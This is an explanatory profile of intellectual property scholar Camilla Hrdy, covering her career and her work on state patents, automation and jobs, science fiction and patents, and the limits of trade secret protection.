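# Camilla A. Hrdy: Career and Work on Patents, Trade Secrets and AI

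## Who is Camilla Hrdy, and what has her career been?

Camilla A. Hrdy is an American legal scholar who works on intellectual property, the law of rights over inventions, brands, creative works and confidential information. According to her *Resume*, she has co-directed the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law since 2 April 2026 and has been Professor of Law at Rutgers Law School in Camden, New Jersey, since 23 April 2026. She began with patents and now writes mostly about trade secrets. Her Rutgers Law School profile, *Camilla Hrdy*, also lists artificial intelligence, technological unemployment, noncompetes and science fiction as research fields.

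### Patents and trade secrets

An American inventor can protect a new idea with a patent or as a trade secret. A patent gives the inventor a time-limited right to exclude others from the invention in exchange for publishing how it works. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Trade secret protection has no fixed term, but it is narrower because the owner can sue only for misappropriation, which is acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or deception, or in breach of a duty.

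If a soft drink has a secret recipe, trade secret law generally allows a rival to buy a bottle, analyse it in a laboratory and sell a copy, which is called reverse engineering. The rival may not bribe an employee for the recipe. If the maker had patented the recipe instead, anyone could read it, but nobody else could sell the drink until the patent expired.

Trade secret owners once had to bring civil claims under state law. In 2016 Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which also lets them sue under federal law in federal court. Judges are still working out its basic terms. On 3 November 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave guidance on what counts as a trade secret (Toren, 2026, *Second Circuit Clarifies DTSA Pleading Standards*).

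### From the history of science to state patents

Hrdy studied the history of science before she turned to law. She earned a BA in the subject from Harvard in June 2005 and won a Hoopes Prize for her senior thesis, *The Weight of the World*. In July 2007 she earned an MPhil in the history and philosophy of science and medicine from Cambridge, with a first and the Jennifer Redhead Prize for her essays. She was still interested in the field in January 2019, when she blogged about Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, and the rhetoric of "balance" in intellectual property law.

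She earned her law degree at Berkeley in June 2010, with a certificate in law and technology. As a student in the school's technology law clinic, she worked for Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes free copyright licences, and wrote an empirical report with David Marty on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. From August 2010 to August 2011, she clerked for Judge Janis Graham Jack of the federal district court in Corpus Christi, Texas.

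After her clerkship, Hrdy was a visiting scholar at the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology from August 2011 to August 2012. She studied early state patent laws, her first research subject, under Robert Merges, a leading patent scholar and the author of popular casebooks. The federal government now grants patents, but American states once had their own patent laws. Hrdy published three articles on state patents in 2013. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, later cited the historical one in *Oil States*, a 2018 case about whether the Patent Office may cancel patents it has already granted.

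By then she was at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which studies law and technology, first as a visiting fellow (2012 to 2013) and then in residence (2013 to 2014). There she broadened her research from state patents to the other ways a state or city might encourage invention. In March 2014 she and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar now at Stanford, organised a conference called Innovation Beyond IP. They wanted papers on grants, prizes, tax incentives and regulation, and on how these should combine with patents. Hrdy presented her own work on local incentives for bringing inventions to market. At a second conference a year later she presented "Cluster Competition", a paper on regional concentrations of innovative firms that she published in 2016. Two fellowships from George Mason University, from 2012 to 2016, gave her more workshops for trying out drafts.

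Hrdy began teaching trade secrets at the University of Pennsylvania, where she was a fellow of the Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition from August 2014 to August 2016. She taught patent law there with R. Polk Wagner and, in spring 2016, her own course on trade secrets. In March 2016, she moderated a debate between James Pooley, Sharon Sandeen and Christopher Seaman on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which Congress passed that spring. She later wrote articles with both Sandeen and Seaman.

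### Akron and Rutgers

Hrdy joined the University of Akron School of Law as an assistant professor in August 2016. She became associate professor in May 2019, research professor in January 2021 and Professor of Intellectual Property Law in July 2022, and stayed until June 2024. She taught trade secrets in her first semester and trademark law every spring from 2017. At Akron she published her work on inventions that eliminate jobs and most of her articles on the limits of trade secrecy. The school gave her its prize for outstanding faculty publication five times between 2017 and 2023.

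Hrdy helped to organise the small group of legal scholars who study trade secrecy. In July 2020 she convened an online workshop whose members included Sandeen, Elizabeth Rowe, Deepa Varadarajan, David Levine and Charles Tait Graves, a practising lawyer who also teaches the subject. She ran it again in January 2023, with Sandeen, and in January 2024. From August 2021 to August 2023 she was also a visiting scholar at New York University's Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy.

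Her most practical role is at the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit in which judges, lawyers and academics write guidance on unsettled areas of law. She belongs to its working group on trade secrets, and since December 2021 she has been senior editor of the team drafting guidance on protecting trade secrets and confidential information through contract. Hrdy and Seaman were soon studying a related problem, confidentiality agreements that cover more than trade secrets, for an article that the *Yale Law Journal* published in 2024.

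Hrdy joined Rutgers as an associate professor in September 2024 and has since taught contracts, trademarks and trade secrets. In March 2026, she and Ryan Vacca held a symposium at the University of Missouri for the tenth anniversary of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. In April, she was promoted, became co-director of the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, and received the Rutgers-Camden chancellor's award for research. In May, she received a research fellowship from the university's Board of Trustees.

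### Written Description

Throughout these moves Hrdy has written for the blog Written Description, which Ouellette started in February 2011, in her last year as a law student at Yale. The blog is named after the patent law rule that an applicant must describe the invention in writing. Ouellette (2019) explained in *Why Do I Blog* that several blogs already reported patent news, but it was hard to find anything about new academic work on patents. Some of her posts only summarise an article, but the ones she likes best also relate it to other work and discuss its implications and limits. Readers in all three branches of the federal government have told her that they value the posts. The bloggers take no advertising or payment, according to Written Description's *Authors & Policies*.

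Ouellette (2013) introduced Hrdy to readers on 21 August 2013 as a blogger "for the coming year". Hrdy was still posting in December 2025. In her first post, on 23 August 2013, she asked whether state incentives for innovation work. She discussed a paper by Moretti and Wilson and connected the question to a conference talk she had given on 8 August. She wrote that states were offering tax credits and competitive awards in the hope of growing their own Silicon Valleys, and that a self-sustaining cluster could in theory have large effects on patenting.

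The selected posts in Hrdy's résumé give a fair picture of how her interests moved toward trade secrets. One of the eleven posts she lists from August 2013 to March 2015 concerns trade secrets, compared with five of the six from 2025. The early post reviews Seaman's case against making trade secrecy a federal matter.

In most of her posts, Hrdy picks a recent article, states the received view and the author's challenge to it, and then adds her own doubts or a relevant case. Several posts are interviews, and others start from the news. In September 2019, she wrote on Written Description about the indictment of Anthony Levandowski, a former Google employee whom prosecutors accused of downloading about 14,000 files on self-driving cars before he left for Uber. She pointed out that disloyalty to an employer is not in itself illegal, and that a civil claim fails if the files held no trade secret.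 The criminal statute uses the same definition of a trade secret but also covers attempts, so a jury could convict Levandowski of trying to steal secrets that never existed. Hrdy found this odd because it punishes the disloyalty and makes the existence of a secret almost irrelevant. She also suggested that some of the information might have been Levandowski's own general knowledge and skill, and referred readers to her forthcoming article on that subject.

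Hrdy also uses the blog to share views she is not yet sure of. When Congress debated the DTSA, critics feared "inevitable disclosure" injunctions, which keep a departing employee out of a new job on the theory that the work would unavoidably draw on the old employer's secrets. Congress added a clause meant to limit them. Three years later, in May 2019, Hrdy made the "preliminary observation" that judges did not seem to treat the clause as a new restriction. In October 2025 she published answers to audience questions about her work on AI and trade secrecy, and invited readers to tell her if they disagreed with the law or with her account of the technology (Written Description, 2025).

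Because the field is small, the blog's reviews carry a risk of bias. Hrdy has written posts about Seaman, Rowe, Varadarajan and Graves, all of them members of her workshops and two of them her co-authors. In 2019, before a panel on patent blogs that Hrdy moderated, Ouellette asked her fellow bloggers how they should handle bias and whether they must raise counterarguments to work they highlight. Hrdy sometimes criticizes colleagues' work. In October 2019 she used the blog to announce a published reply to Varadarajan and Joseph Fishman, who wanted to let departing employees put trade secrets to new and unforeseeable uses. Hrdy thought that owners should generally be able to sue over such uses.

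### One post in detail

Hrdy's post of 27 August 2022 is a good example of her interviews. Federal agencies hold a great deal of confidential information from the companies they regulate. Christopher Morten, then at Columbia Law School, had written an article arguing that agencies may often release this information, contrary to the common view. His examples included Moderna's process for making its Covid vaccine, which the health department almost certainly knew in detail, and the defective software in Boeing's 737 Max, which the aviation regulator would not disclose. In *Christopher Morten*, Hrdy (2022) put the objections to him one at a time.

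Hrdy started with the Trade Secrets Act of 1948, which had nearly stopped her from taking Morten's argument seriously. The Act makes it a crime, with up to a year in prison, for federal officials to disclose companies' secrets, but only if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". Morten's argument relies on that exception. If Congress has given an agency power to publish the information, and the agency's own regulations allow it, then the law authorises the disclosure. Hrdy admitted that this looked obvious in hindsight and that she had not made the connection herself. When she asked about the many agencies whose regulations forbid disclosure, Morten agreed that they would have to change their rules first.

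Morten next addressed the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets from the public's right to see government records. He answered that the exemption allows an agency to withhold a secret but doesn't require it to. The constitutional objection was harder to answer, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. On Morten's reading, the Court found a taking only where the agency had promised secrecy and then broken the promise, so an agency that makes no promise owes nothing. If an agency did promise secrecy, it may still disclose the secret for a public use, but the company can claim compensation.

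Morten thought a company could not sue under the DTSA instead, because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from such suits. On 2 September Hrdy updated the post to add two provisions of the Act that support his view, since both exempt "otherwise lawful" government conduct. She noted that the question was still unsettled.

By the end of the conversation, Morten had persuaded Hrdy that agencies could disclose more than they do, provided that their statutes and regulations allow it and they are open with companies from the start. The conversation's weakness is that nobody spoke for the companies. Only Morten raised the risk that firms will stop sharing information with regulators, when he mentioned Rowe's work on it. He did stress that agencies should use the power rarely, and the published version of *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten 2023) proposed bounded "gardens" in which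 regulators admit noncommercial users and keep competitors out.

In her questions to Morten, Hrdy said that a trade secret, unlike a patent, is a relational right. It exists only if the owner took reasonable measures to protect the information, and it is misappropriated only if someone owed a duty of confidentiality. The second condition is too narrow as a statement of the law, since a burglar who steals a recipe is liable without owing its owner any such duty. It fits the agencies well enough, because they obtain the information lawfully, so whether they misappropriate it depends on what they promised. Near the end she gave another reason for her sympathy with the proposal, which she had developed in a 2021 article with Mark Lemley of Stanford. Much secret information loses its value with time, and some of it, she said, belongs more "in a museum than in a vault".

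## What has she argued about patents, innovation policy and jobs?

Hrdy's first articles were about federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. The Constitution's Intellectual Property Clause lets Congress secure exclusive rights for inventors but does not specify whether states may grant patents too.

### State patents and local incentives

Hrdy (2013), in *State Patent Laws in the Age of Laissez Faire*, found that some eminent judges of the early nineteenth century believed states could still grant patents. Her main case is the monopoly on running steamboats in New York's waters, which the state legislature gave to Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton. When rivals started a competing line, Chancellor John Lansing, who was uneasy about monopolies, refused to stop them. James Kent, the chief justice of New York's supreme court, disagreed and held that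 states had kept a power to grant patents alongside Congress. The US Supreme Court ended the monopoly in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) on the basis of federal power over shipping, and left the patent question open.

Hrdy asked why people defended state patents in an age that supposedly distrusted government intervention. The colonies and early states had cared more about results than novelty, so they might grant a patent to someone who brought in a useful technology even if people elsewhere already knew of it. Federal patents covered only inventions that were new everywhere. Congress did not consider whether an invention was good for society, and the owner did not have to use it in any particular place. Federal patents could therefore fail to support costly machines of unproven value, such as the steamboat. A state patent let a legislature encourage investment in them without spending public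 money.

Hrdy later proposed that states start granting patents again. In *State Patents as a Solution to Underinvestment in Innovation*, she wrote that states have little money for risky work in fields such as alternative energy, yet offer businesses billions of dollars in incentives each year. According to an outside summary, Nexus-Decode's *State patents vs US patents* (2013), she claimed three advantages for a state patent: its owner would have exclusive rights in a single state, rivals could no longer patent the same invention, and useful knowledge would spill over to everyone else.

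Hrdy also saw state patents as a way to reform patent policy without Congress. A state could offer shorter terms in fast-moving industries, demand fuller disclosure or restrict patents for firms that make nothing. Written Description (2013) reported that lobbyists who can block such reforms in Washington would struggle to block them in all fifty states, and that reformers would need only one state to go first. The weakness is that inventors would have to disclose their inventions to the whole world in return for exclusivity in a single state. Federal courts might also strike down state patents for competing with the national system.

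By 2015 Hrdy had turned from state patents to state funding for innovation. "Commercialization Awards" (2015) deals with public support for turning a working idea into a product that people can buy. "Patent Nationally, Innovate Locally" (2016) proposes that Congress keep a single patent system while states and cities finance innovation directly.

### State laws against abusive patent claims

Patents and grants both add to an inventor's rewards. Vermont passed a law in May 2013 that reduces those rewards by prohibiting "bad faith assertions of patent infringement", and most states have since passed similar laws. The laws were aimed at patent trolls, firms that make no products and earn their money by demanding royalties, often from small businesses that cannot afford a lawsuit. Both the recipient of such a demand and the state's attorney general can sue the patent owner in state court. When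 a patent owner accused Sumitomo Electric Lightwave of infringement in North Carolina, the company filed a counterclaim under that state's law, and the owner dropped the case without any payment.

Hrdy (2018), in *The Reemergence of State Anti-Patent Law*, showed that these laws had precedents from about 150 years earlier, although commentators had called them the first of their kind. In the late nineteenth century, state legislatures regulated patent sales after farmers and housewives complained about salesmen who pressed fake or worthless patent rights on them. Courts at first struck down these rules. In 1870, for example, a federal court rejected Indiana's law, holding that only Congress had power over inventors' exclusive rights.

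The Supreme Court preserved part of the states' power in *Allen v. Riley* (1906). Kansas required anyone selling patent rights to file copies of the patent in the county and swear that they were genuine. The Court upheld the law because the burden was not "oppressive or unreasonable", but warned that a state could not prevent the sale of patents within its borders.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, has used different tests since the 1980s. One is a form of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The judges ask whether a state law obstructs the purposes of the Patent Act, relying on Supreme Court cases about state trade secret law. They also treat a patent owner's demand as a petition to the government, which the First Amendment protects.

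Hrdy thinks the court should drop both tests and go back to *Allen*. Precedents about trade secrets are a poor guide to laws against trolls, because trade secret law gives inventors an extra incentive, while anti-troll laws weaken a right that Congress has already granted. She argues that the newer trade secret cases have not replaced *Allen*, since the Supreme Court has never overruled it and those cases concern a different kind of law. The history supports her, but "reasonable" is a loose standard, and judges could disagree about it as much as they do about the present tests.

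Her argument about who sets the limits and how doesn't depend on whether the laws are wise. Ford (2017) defended the laws as policy in *The Uneasy Case for Patent Federalism*. He argued that small businesses have more influence in state capitals than most patent owners do, and that they used it to get laws that affect only the most troublesome cases, such as nuisance suits and claims against ordinary users of a technology.

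### Intellectual property and the end of work

Hrdy's first extended work on automation began as a February 2018 talk titled "Technological Un/employment". The article, "Intellectual Property and the End of Work", appeared in volume 71 of the Florida Law Review (2019), though her résumé incorrectly lists volume 70.

She started from official figures on jobs in "IP-intensive" industries, those that hold many patents, trademarks or copyrights for their size. The US Patent Office and another agency in the Department of Commerce had classed 81 of 313 industries this way. In 2014 those 81 supported 45.5 million jobs, about 30 percent of US employment, and paid average weekly wages 46 percent higher than other industries did. Officials and members of Congress had long argued that stronger patents create jobs, and these figures seemed to prove it.

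In a version of the paper posted on the blog Written Description, Hrdy first objected that the figures don't show that intellectual property caused the hiring, which the agencies themselves conceded. These industries may simply have good products and unusually skilled staff. She was willing to accept this weakness because exclusive rights probably do raise profits, and firms spend some of the profit on wages. Her more serious objection was that the agencies had left out everybody who works in other industries. They counted the jobs at software companies, but not the jobs that the software replaces. The category also oddly includes grocery stores, with about 3.4 million jobs, because it covers industries that rely on trademarks.

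Hrdy was worried about grocery cashiers, among other workers. One of her examples is a self-checkout system patented by NCR, which said in the patent that it aimed to cut labor costs by having employees step in less often. She calls this a labor-displacing innovation, one that removes or greatly reduces the paid human work a task requires. Many inventions save labor without displacing anyone, such as the long-armed gardening shears among the more than 90,000 results she found when she searched Google Patents for "labor saving".

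Economists call job losses from new technology technological unemployment, and they have usually expected new jobs to make up for them. In the standard example, the economist James Bessen found that banks hired more tellers after installing cash machines, probably because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Hrdy doubted that new jobs would keep replacing lost ones. She argued that machines were taking over more tasks, and faster, and that demand for goods has limits, especially if customers have lost their wages. She added that the remaining jobs might be bad and that the good ones would go to the most educated people.

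She added two hypotheses about intellectual property to this old debate. One, the Incentive Effect, starts from the usual justification for patents, which is that an exclusive right raises the expected profit from an invention, so people invent more and bring more to market. Some of these inventions will save labor, and some of those will displace workers. Effective intellectual property law should therefore speed up both the loss of jobs to machines and the creation of new jobs.

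The Distribution Effect describes how intellectual property changes who gets the money. Because nobody else may sell a protected technology, its owner can charge more for it. The owner then competes for the engineers and programmers who can produce more such technology, which raises their pay. Demand falls for the workers whose skills the machines replace, so the gap between the two groups widens.

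Hrdy thought both claims were hard to disagree with. The Distribution Effect is the safer claim. The Incentive Effect depends on patents causing a good deal of invention that would not have happened otherwise, and a patent can also slow automation, since the owner's high price puts off some buyers until the patent expires. She did not estimate the size of either effect in the post, so it is hard to tell how much automation is due to patents and how much to other causes, such as cheaper computers.

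Her case study is the self-driving truck. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, gives the figures in her Jotwell review. The United States had 3.5 million professional truck drivers, with a median salary of about $40,000, while engineers developing self-driving vehicles generally earned more than $200,000. Together the drivers earned roughly $140 billion a year. If trucks drove themselves, some of that money would reach shoppers as lower prices, some would stay with trucking companies, and some would go to the owners of the driving technology, who could keep more if their exclusive rights were stronger. Truck drivers cannot easily or quickly become engineers, and there would not be enough engineering jobs for them anyway, because even the whole $140 billion would pay for only 700,000 engineers at $200,000 each.

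### Bans, patents and a robot tax

Hrdy thinks the law should intervene, mostly for fairness. In 2015 California accounted for 40,196 patents and Mississippi for 138, which made California's rate per resident about 22 times Mississippi's. If patents bring good jobs to a few places and help eliminate jobs in others, she finds it disturbing that the government grants them without regard to the result. She also suggested that automation harms workers in ways that inventors ignore, though she admitted that this was open to dispute on technical grounds.

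Hrdy rejected an outright ban on labor-displacing machines because she argued it would hold back productivity and "put nothing in anyone's pocket". She also rejected the older idea of refusing to patent them. Elizabeth I did this in 1589, when she turned down William Lee's request for a patent on his knitting machine because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. Hrdy pointed out that a refusal would do less today, since the inventor would lose only the exclusive right and anyone could still use the machine. She objected partly because it would ask too much of the Patent Office, since examiners trained to judge whether an invention is new would have to predict its effect on employment.

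The remaining option was a tax, with the proceeds going to education or, if work ever ran out altogether, to a basic income. Bill Gates had suggested taxing companies that use robots. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2017), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, also focused mainly on taxing employers, who might, for example, lose their tax deductions for automated workers. Hrdy preferred to tax the owners of the technology, such as Oracle, rather than a family shop that buys Oracle's software to save money. But Oracle could pass at least part of the tax on to the shop.

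The main objection to any such tax is that it would hurt productivity, and with it the whole economy. Hrdy quoted Milton Friedman's joke that if you want jobs, you should give workers spoons instead of shovels. She answered that she was "a huge supporter of innovation" and thought it good for jobs and welfare in the long run. She therefore thought the tax should be large enough to redistribute some of the gains and perhaps slow automation, but too small to stop it.

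However, a tax of only 5 percent of what the truck drivers used to earn would raise $7 billion a year, or $2,000 per driver. That might pay for a training course but would not replace a $40,000 salary.

The draft got attention quickly. Crouch (2018), in *Prof Hrdy*, recommended the blog post to readers of the patent blog Patently-O on 5 March and highlighted her observation that technology tends to raise demand for skilled workers and lower it for unskilled ones. He subtitled his comment "When Inventions Kill Jobs". Hrdy replied on 15 March with "A Response to 'Innovation Kills Jobs'". She had put a slash in "un/employment" in her own title because she thought that technology both creates and destroys jobs.

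In a hostile 2018 reply on IPWatchdog, a website for patent professionals, the writer accused her of applauding Elizabeth's treatment of Lee, although she had rejected that policy. His better point was that the government would have to decide which technologies to tax, and officials are bad at guessing where technology will lead. In the 1970s, he wrote, they would have asked IBM's executives about the future of computing and turned Bill Gates away. Hrdy rejected denying patents for much the same reason. A tax is still easier to run, because the government can wait to see which jobs disappear, whereas the Patent Office has to decide before most inventions reach the market.

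Samuelson's February 2020 review was warmer. She called the article fascinating and provocative and thought it worth reading whether or not one agreed with it. Jotwell publishes reviews of work its contributors like, so praise is expected, and Samuelson mostly explained the argument without testing it.

Employment figures have not shown whether the forecast Hrdy made in 2018 and 2019 was right. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider scenarios for AI, including one in which machines become so cheap and capable that human expertise loses its economic value. They share her concern about distribution, but they also fear for democracy, because most adults in that scenario would no longer have much earning power.

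In "Innovation or Jobs?" (2020), Hrdy applied the same question to public financing for innovation, returning to her earlier work on state and local incentives. Politicians often promise that a subsidy will produce both innovation and jobs, but if she is right about automation, they may have to choose between the two.

### Science fiction and patents

A patent applicant must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, a requirement called enablement, and must show that it has a credible use. Robert Heinlein therefore could not have patented the self-driving car he described in a 1941 novel. Hrdy and Brean (2023) explained in a guest post on Patently-O that time machines and teleportation fail both requirements. Daniel Brean, then a patent lawyer at Philips, has written three articles with Hrdy on science fiction. In the earliest, *Enabling Science Fiction*, Hrdy and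 Brean (2021) argued that stories can still advance technology by giving scientists an idea of what might one day be possible.

In their next article, *The Patent Law Origins of Science Fiction*, Hrdy and Brean (2024) argue that patent law helped to shape the genre itself. They used unpublished sources to study Hugo Gernsback, who in 1926 founded the first magazine devoted entirely to science fiction. Gernsback held dozens of patents and thought that a good story resembled one, because both describe a new invention to the public and may lead a reader to build something. In 1952 he urged Congress to let authors patent some of the inventions in their stories. Hrdy and Brean accept that most stories don't contain enough detail for anyone to make the inventions they describe, but they think Gernsback was right that a story can be a "stimulus" to inventors. They reject his proposal because it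 could have let the heirs of H. G. Wells sue physicists for working on time travel.

In "Testing the Gernsback Hypothesis" (2025), Hrdy and Brean looked for evidence of that stimulus. The hypothesis holds in a particular case only if a story contains useful technical ideas, an inventor absorbs them, and they influence what the inventor makes. Hrdy and Brean tried four ways of finding such cases.

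They began by matching inventions in fiction with later patents, but soon found that a story's coming first does little to prove it influenced the inventor. Gernsback described something like radar in 1911, before Robert Watson-Watt worked on it, but Watson-Watt had never read the story. A word coined in fiction is better evidence of influence. "Metaverse" entered the patent record only after Neal Stephenson used it in *Snow Crash* in 1992, and a New York University patent filed in 1997 refers to it openly.

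They then looked for fiction among the prior art, the earlier knowledge that examiners use to decide whether an invention is new. An examiner once rejected a patent on a waterbed because Heinlein had already described a hydraulic bed, and the inventor had to add technical detail to get his patent. Such cases are rare because stories seldom explain how an invention works, and an examiner who has about eighteen hours for each application will usually look for a journal article instead.

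Looser mentions in the text of patents are more common. Isaac Asimov's name turned up 75 times in Google Patents, often in connection with his Three Laws of Robotics, and "Star Trek" turned up in more than 3,000 documents. These raw counts aren't compared with how often patents mention other books or films, and a mention may mean very little. One Google patent mentioned an Asimov novel only as an example of something to search for.

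The best evidence came from inventors' own accounts. Simon Lake, who patented a submarine in 1900, called Jules Verne "the director-general of my life" and said he had set out to improve on Verne's *Nautilus*. Even these accounts need checking. Martin Cooper later admitted that he had gone along with a popular but untrue story that he got the idea for the mobile phone from *Star Trek*.

Hrdy and Brean found little evidence for the strict form of Gernsback's hypothesis, in which fiction supplies technical information that drives invention. They were more confident that science fiction inspires some inventors, because patents mention it even though the law gives applicants hardly any reason to do so. That inference is a little too strong, because patent attorneys write most applications, as they acknowledged, and an attorney may have added a reference to *Star Trek* to make a dull document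 easier to read.

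## Where does she think trade secret protection should end?

Since 2019 Hrdy has written a series of articles on the limits of trade secret protection, which has no fixed term. Most of these limits are already in the law, but she thinks judges often neglect them.

### Abandoned secrets

Hrdy and Lemley argue in *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (Stanford Law Review, 2021) that secrecy alone isn't enough to keep a trade secret protected. They reject the usual view that protection lasts as long as the owner keeps the secret. According to the House of Representatives' report on the DTSA, protection could last "for an unlimited time", and the standard example is the formula for Coca-Cola.

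The DTSA and most state statutes also require the information to have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people don't know it. The owner must meet this requirement at the time of the alleged misappropriation. If Coca-Cola left the soft drink business for good and stopped licensing its formula, Pepsi might still want the formula, but Coca-Cola would gain nothing from keeping it secret. Hrdy and Lemley would treat the formula as abandoned.

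The word "potential" makes Hrdy and Lemley's argument harder. A 1939 definition covered only information that a business was using. It left out start-ups that had not yet had a chance to use their ideas, and firms that had learned at great expense that a process did not work. The drafters of the uniform state law dropped the use requirement and added "potential" value to protect both. Hrdy and Lemley accept that change, but they don't think the mere possibility of licensing a secret one day is enough to keep it protected, because then no secret would ever lapse.

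Hrdy and Lemley base their limit on trademark law. Trademark owners lose a name if they stop using it in commerce and do not intend to resume in the "reasonably foreseeable future". After three consecutive years of disuse, courts presume that the owner has abandoned the name. In 1993 a New York court held that the Dodgers had lost the name "Brooklyn Dodgers" after moving to Los Angeles, even though they had occasionally licensed it. The court vacated the decision when the parties settled. Hrdy and Lemley would similarly ask owners of a disused secret to prove that they plan to profit from it in the foreseeable future, or that keeping it gives them some other competitive advantage. They think judges can do this without a new statute.

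Some judges had already reached similar results without calling it abandonment, which gives Hrdy and Lemley some support, but the cases don't establish a settled rule. In *Taylor v. Babbitt* (2011), enthusiasts restoring a 1930s aircraft asked the aviation regulator for the plane's design specifications. The court rejected the trade secret claim because the manufacturer no longer used the technology and nothing suggested that it would. That case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which uses a slightly different definition of a trade secret. In *MicroStrategy*, a court lifted an injunction protecting a competitive strategy for products that had been off the market for at least seven years. However, another court refused to assume that Dow Corning's first-generation reactor technology was worthless just because newer generations existed, noting that Apple sold several generations of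 iPhone at once.

### The shelved invention

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances pays an engineer to spend three years developing a battery. The company decides to stay out of the battery business, shelves the design and refuses to license it. The engineer leaves and starts a firm to make the battery. On the usual view, his old employer can wait until the battery sells and sue him for misappropriation.

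Under Hrdy and Lemley's rule, the company would have to show that it was benefiting from secrecy when the engineer used the design, or had a real plan to. It could show neither, so its trade secret claim would fail. They argue that the company loses little, since it was not going to make the battery anyway. If the company was right that the idea was bad, the engineer's firm will fail and no harm is done, but if it was wrong, the public gets a product it would otherwise never have seen.

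The result would be different if the company already sold batteries, because it would then benefit from keeping a rival design away from competitors. Becton, Dickinson shelved a project on flow cytometers, instruments that count and analyse cells, and several employees left for Cytek, which soon sold competing machines. Hrdy and Lemley say this was not abandonment, because Becton, Dickinson still sold closely related products. Their rule gives the inventor no priority, so any colleague who had lawfully learned the battery design could use it too.

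One danger is that an engineer might invent something at work, hide it from his employer, and then leave and claim that the company had abandoned it. Hrdy and Lemley answer that employers already face this problem. Many use "trailer clauses", which give them rights to inventions that employees make shortly after leaving. In one case the inventor claimed that his breakthrough had come five days after a six-month clause ran out. They think their rule would add little to the risk, because the employee would have to show that the company knew about the idea and had no intention of using it, which he couldn't do if he had hidden it. They are more worried about employers who claim to have had plans for an old idea only once someone else has made it profitable.

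This is a good answer on hidden inventions, but it leaves the burden of proof unclear. Elsewhere in the article they insist that the owner must prove the secret's value, but here they require the employee to prove that the company had no plans. Most of the evidence about those plans would be in the company's files, so the engineer's case could depend on which rule a judge applied.

He could also lose under contract law if he had signed a confidentiality agreement, since some courts enforce these even when the information is not a trade secret. Hrdy and Lemley think enforcing such a contract against the inventor of a truly expired secret seems to violate public policy. If a court enforces it anyway, they would let the employer recover only money, and no more than a reasonable royalty.

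Under Hrdy and Lemley's rule, trade secret law would not stop a stranger from flying over an abandoned factory to work out its old process, because nobody can misappropriate a trade secret that no longer exists. They accept this awkward consequence and leave burglary and computer hacking to other laws.

### Proving that a secret has value

Abandonment is one way a secret can fail the value requirement, and Hrdy (2022) argued in *The Value in Secrecy* that judges should check for others too. Judges often infer value from the money a company spent developing the information, its efforts to protect it, or the existence of the dispute. Julia Haines, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, contrasted Hrdy's view with that of William Landes and Richard Posner, who held that a secret must be valuable if someone bothers to litigate over it. Hrdy replied that companies sue for many other reasons, and that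 even a closely guarded secret may be worthless compared with what the rest of the industry knows.

She sorted the problems into four "value failures":

- **Amount:** the advantage is trivial. James Pooley, a trade secret lawyer, gives the example of a factory that secretly paints racing stripes on its machines.
- **Causation:** the value does not come from secrecy. A password is important, but keeping it secret does not itself give a company an edge over its rivals.
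- **Type:** the value is of the wrong kind. A company may want to hide the fact that it is breaking the law, but only to protect its reputation.
- **Timing:** the information is out of date, or its value is too speculative.

The requirement also exists outside the United States. Hrdy (2023) pointed out in *Independent Economic Value* that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the EU's trade secrets directive both require information to have "commercial value" because it is secret. Chinese law also refers to commercial value.

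Other scholars share Hrdy's concern but disagree about the solution. Dickinson, in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, also criticises courts for relying on development costs. But he objects to categorical arguments about what type of information "counts" and to fruitless motions early in a case. These objections apply to Hrdy's third category if judges use it to dismiss claims at the outset. Buccafusco et al. (2025) argue that the value requirement fails as a screen, and distinguish a secret's private value from its value to society. A secret that harms the public can still give its owner a competitive advantage, so it would pass Hrdy's test.

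Hrdy's résumé lists citations to "Abandoning Trade Secrets" in three cases: *Providence Title v. Truly Title* in Texas (2021 and 2024), *Health Care Facilities Partners v. Diamond* in Ohio (2023), and *Splunk v. Cribl*, which is now sealed. The citations alone do not show that judges have adopted the abandonment theory. The résumé also lists an August 2023 bulletin by the law firm McGuireWoods on the growing importance of independent economic value.

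### What employees may take with them

In "The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox" (2019), Hrdy addressed the problem that arises when someone who knows a valuable, well-kept secret changes jobs. An employer may tell its staff a trade secret without losing protection if it takes reasonable measures to keep the information secret. But no employer can own an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. The paradox is that the law encourages employers to share secrets with their workers, yet a secret loses protection if it becomes part of that knowledge, skill and experience.

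A baker might learn his employer's secret way of handling dough and, after ten years, do it without thinking. The employer can say that the baker learned the method in confidence, but the baker can reply that it is now simply how he bakes.

An employee's skill can include knowledge that isn't common in the industry. Google's confidentiality agreement excluded "generally known" information, but in January 2022 a California court refused to enforce it because the agreement did not let employees share the skills they had learned at Google with prospective employers. Hrdy called the ruling "quite extreme" in a post on Written Description (2023).

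### Confidentiality agreements that act like noncompetes

Noncompetes bar someone from working for or becoming a competitor. California refuses to enforce them, and most other states require them to be reasonable in length and geographic reach. Courts have usually been more willing to enforce confidentiality agreements because they restrict only the use and disclosure of information. Hrdy and Seaman's *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) cites a survey estimating that about 57 percent of American employees were definitely or probably bound by a confidentiality agreement in 2017.

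Some of these agreements cover almost everything a worker knows. One securities trader had promised to keep confidential any information "used or usable in" trading securities, with no time limit. He argued that this would bar him from trading for the rest of his life, and in 2020 a California appeals court held that the provisions operated as a noncompete.

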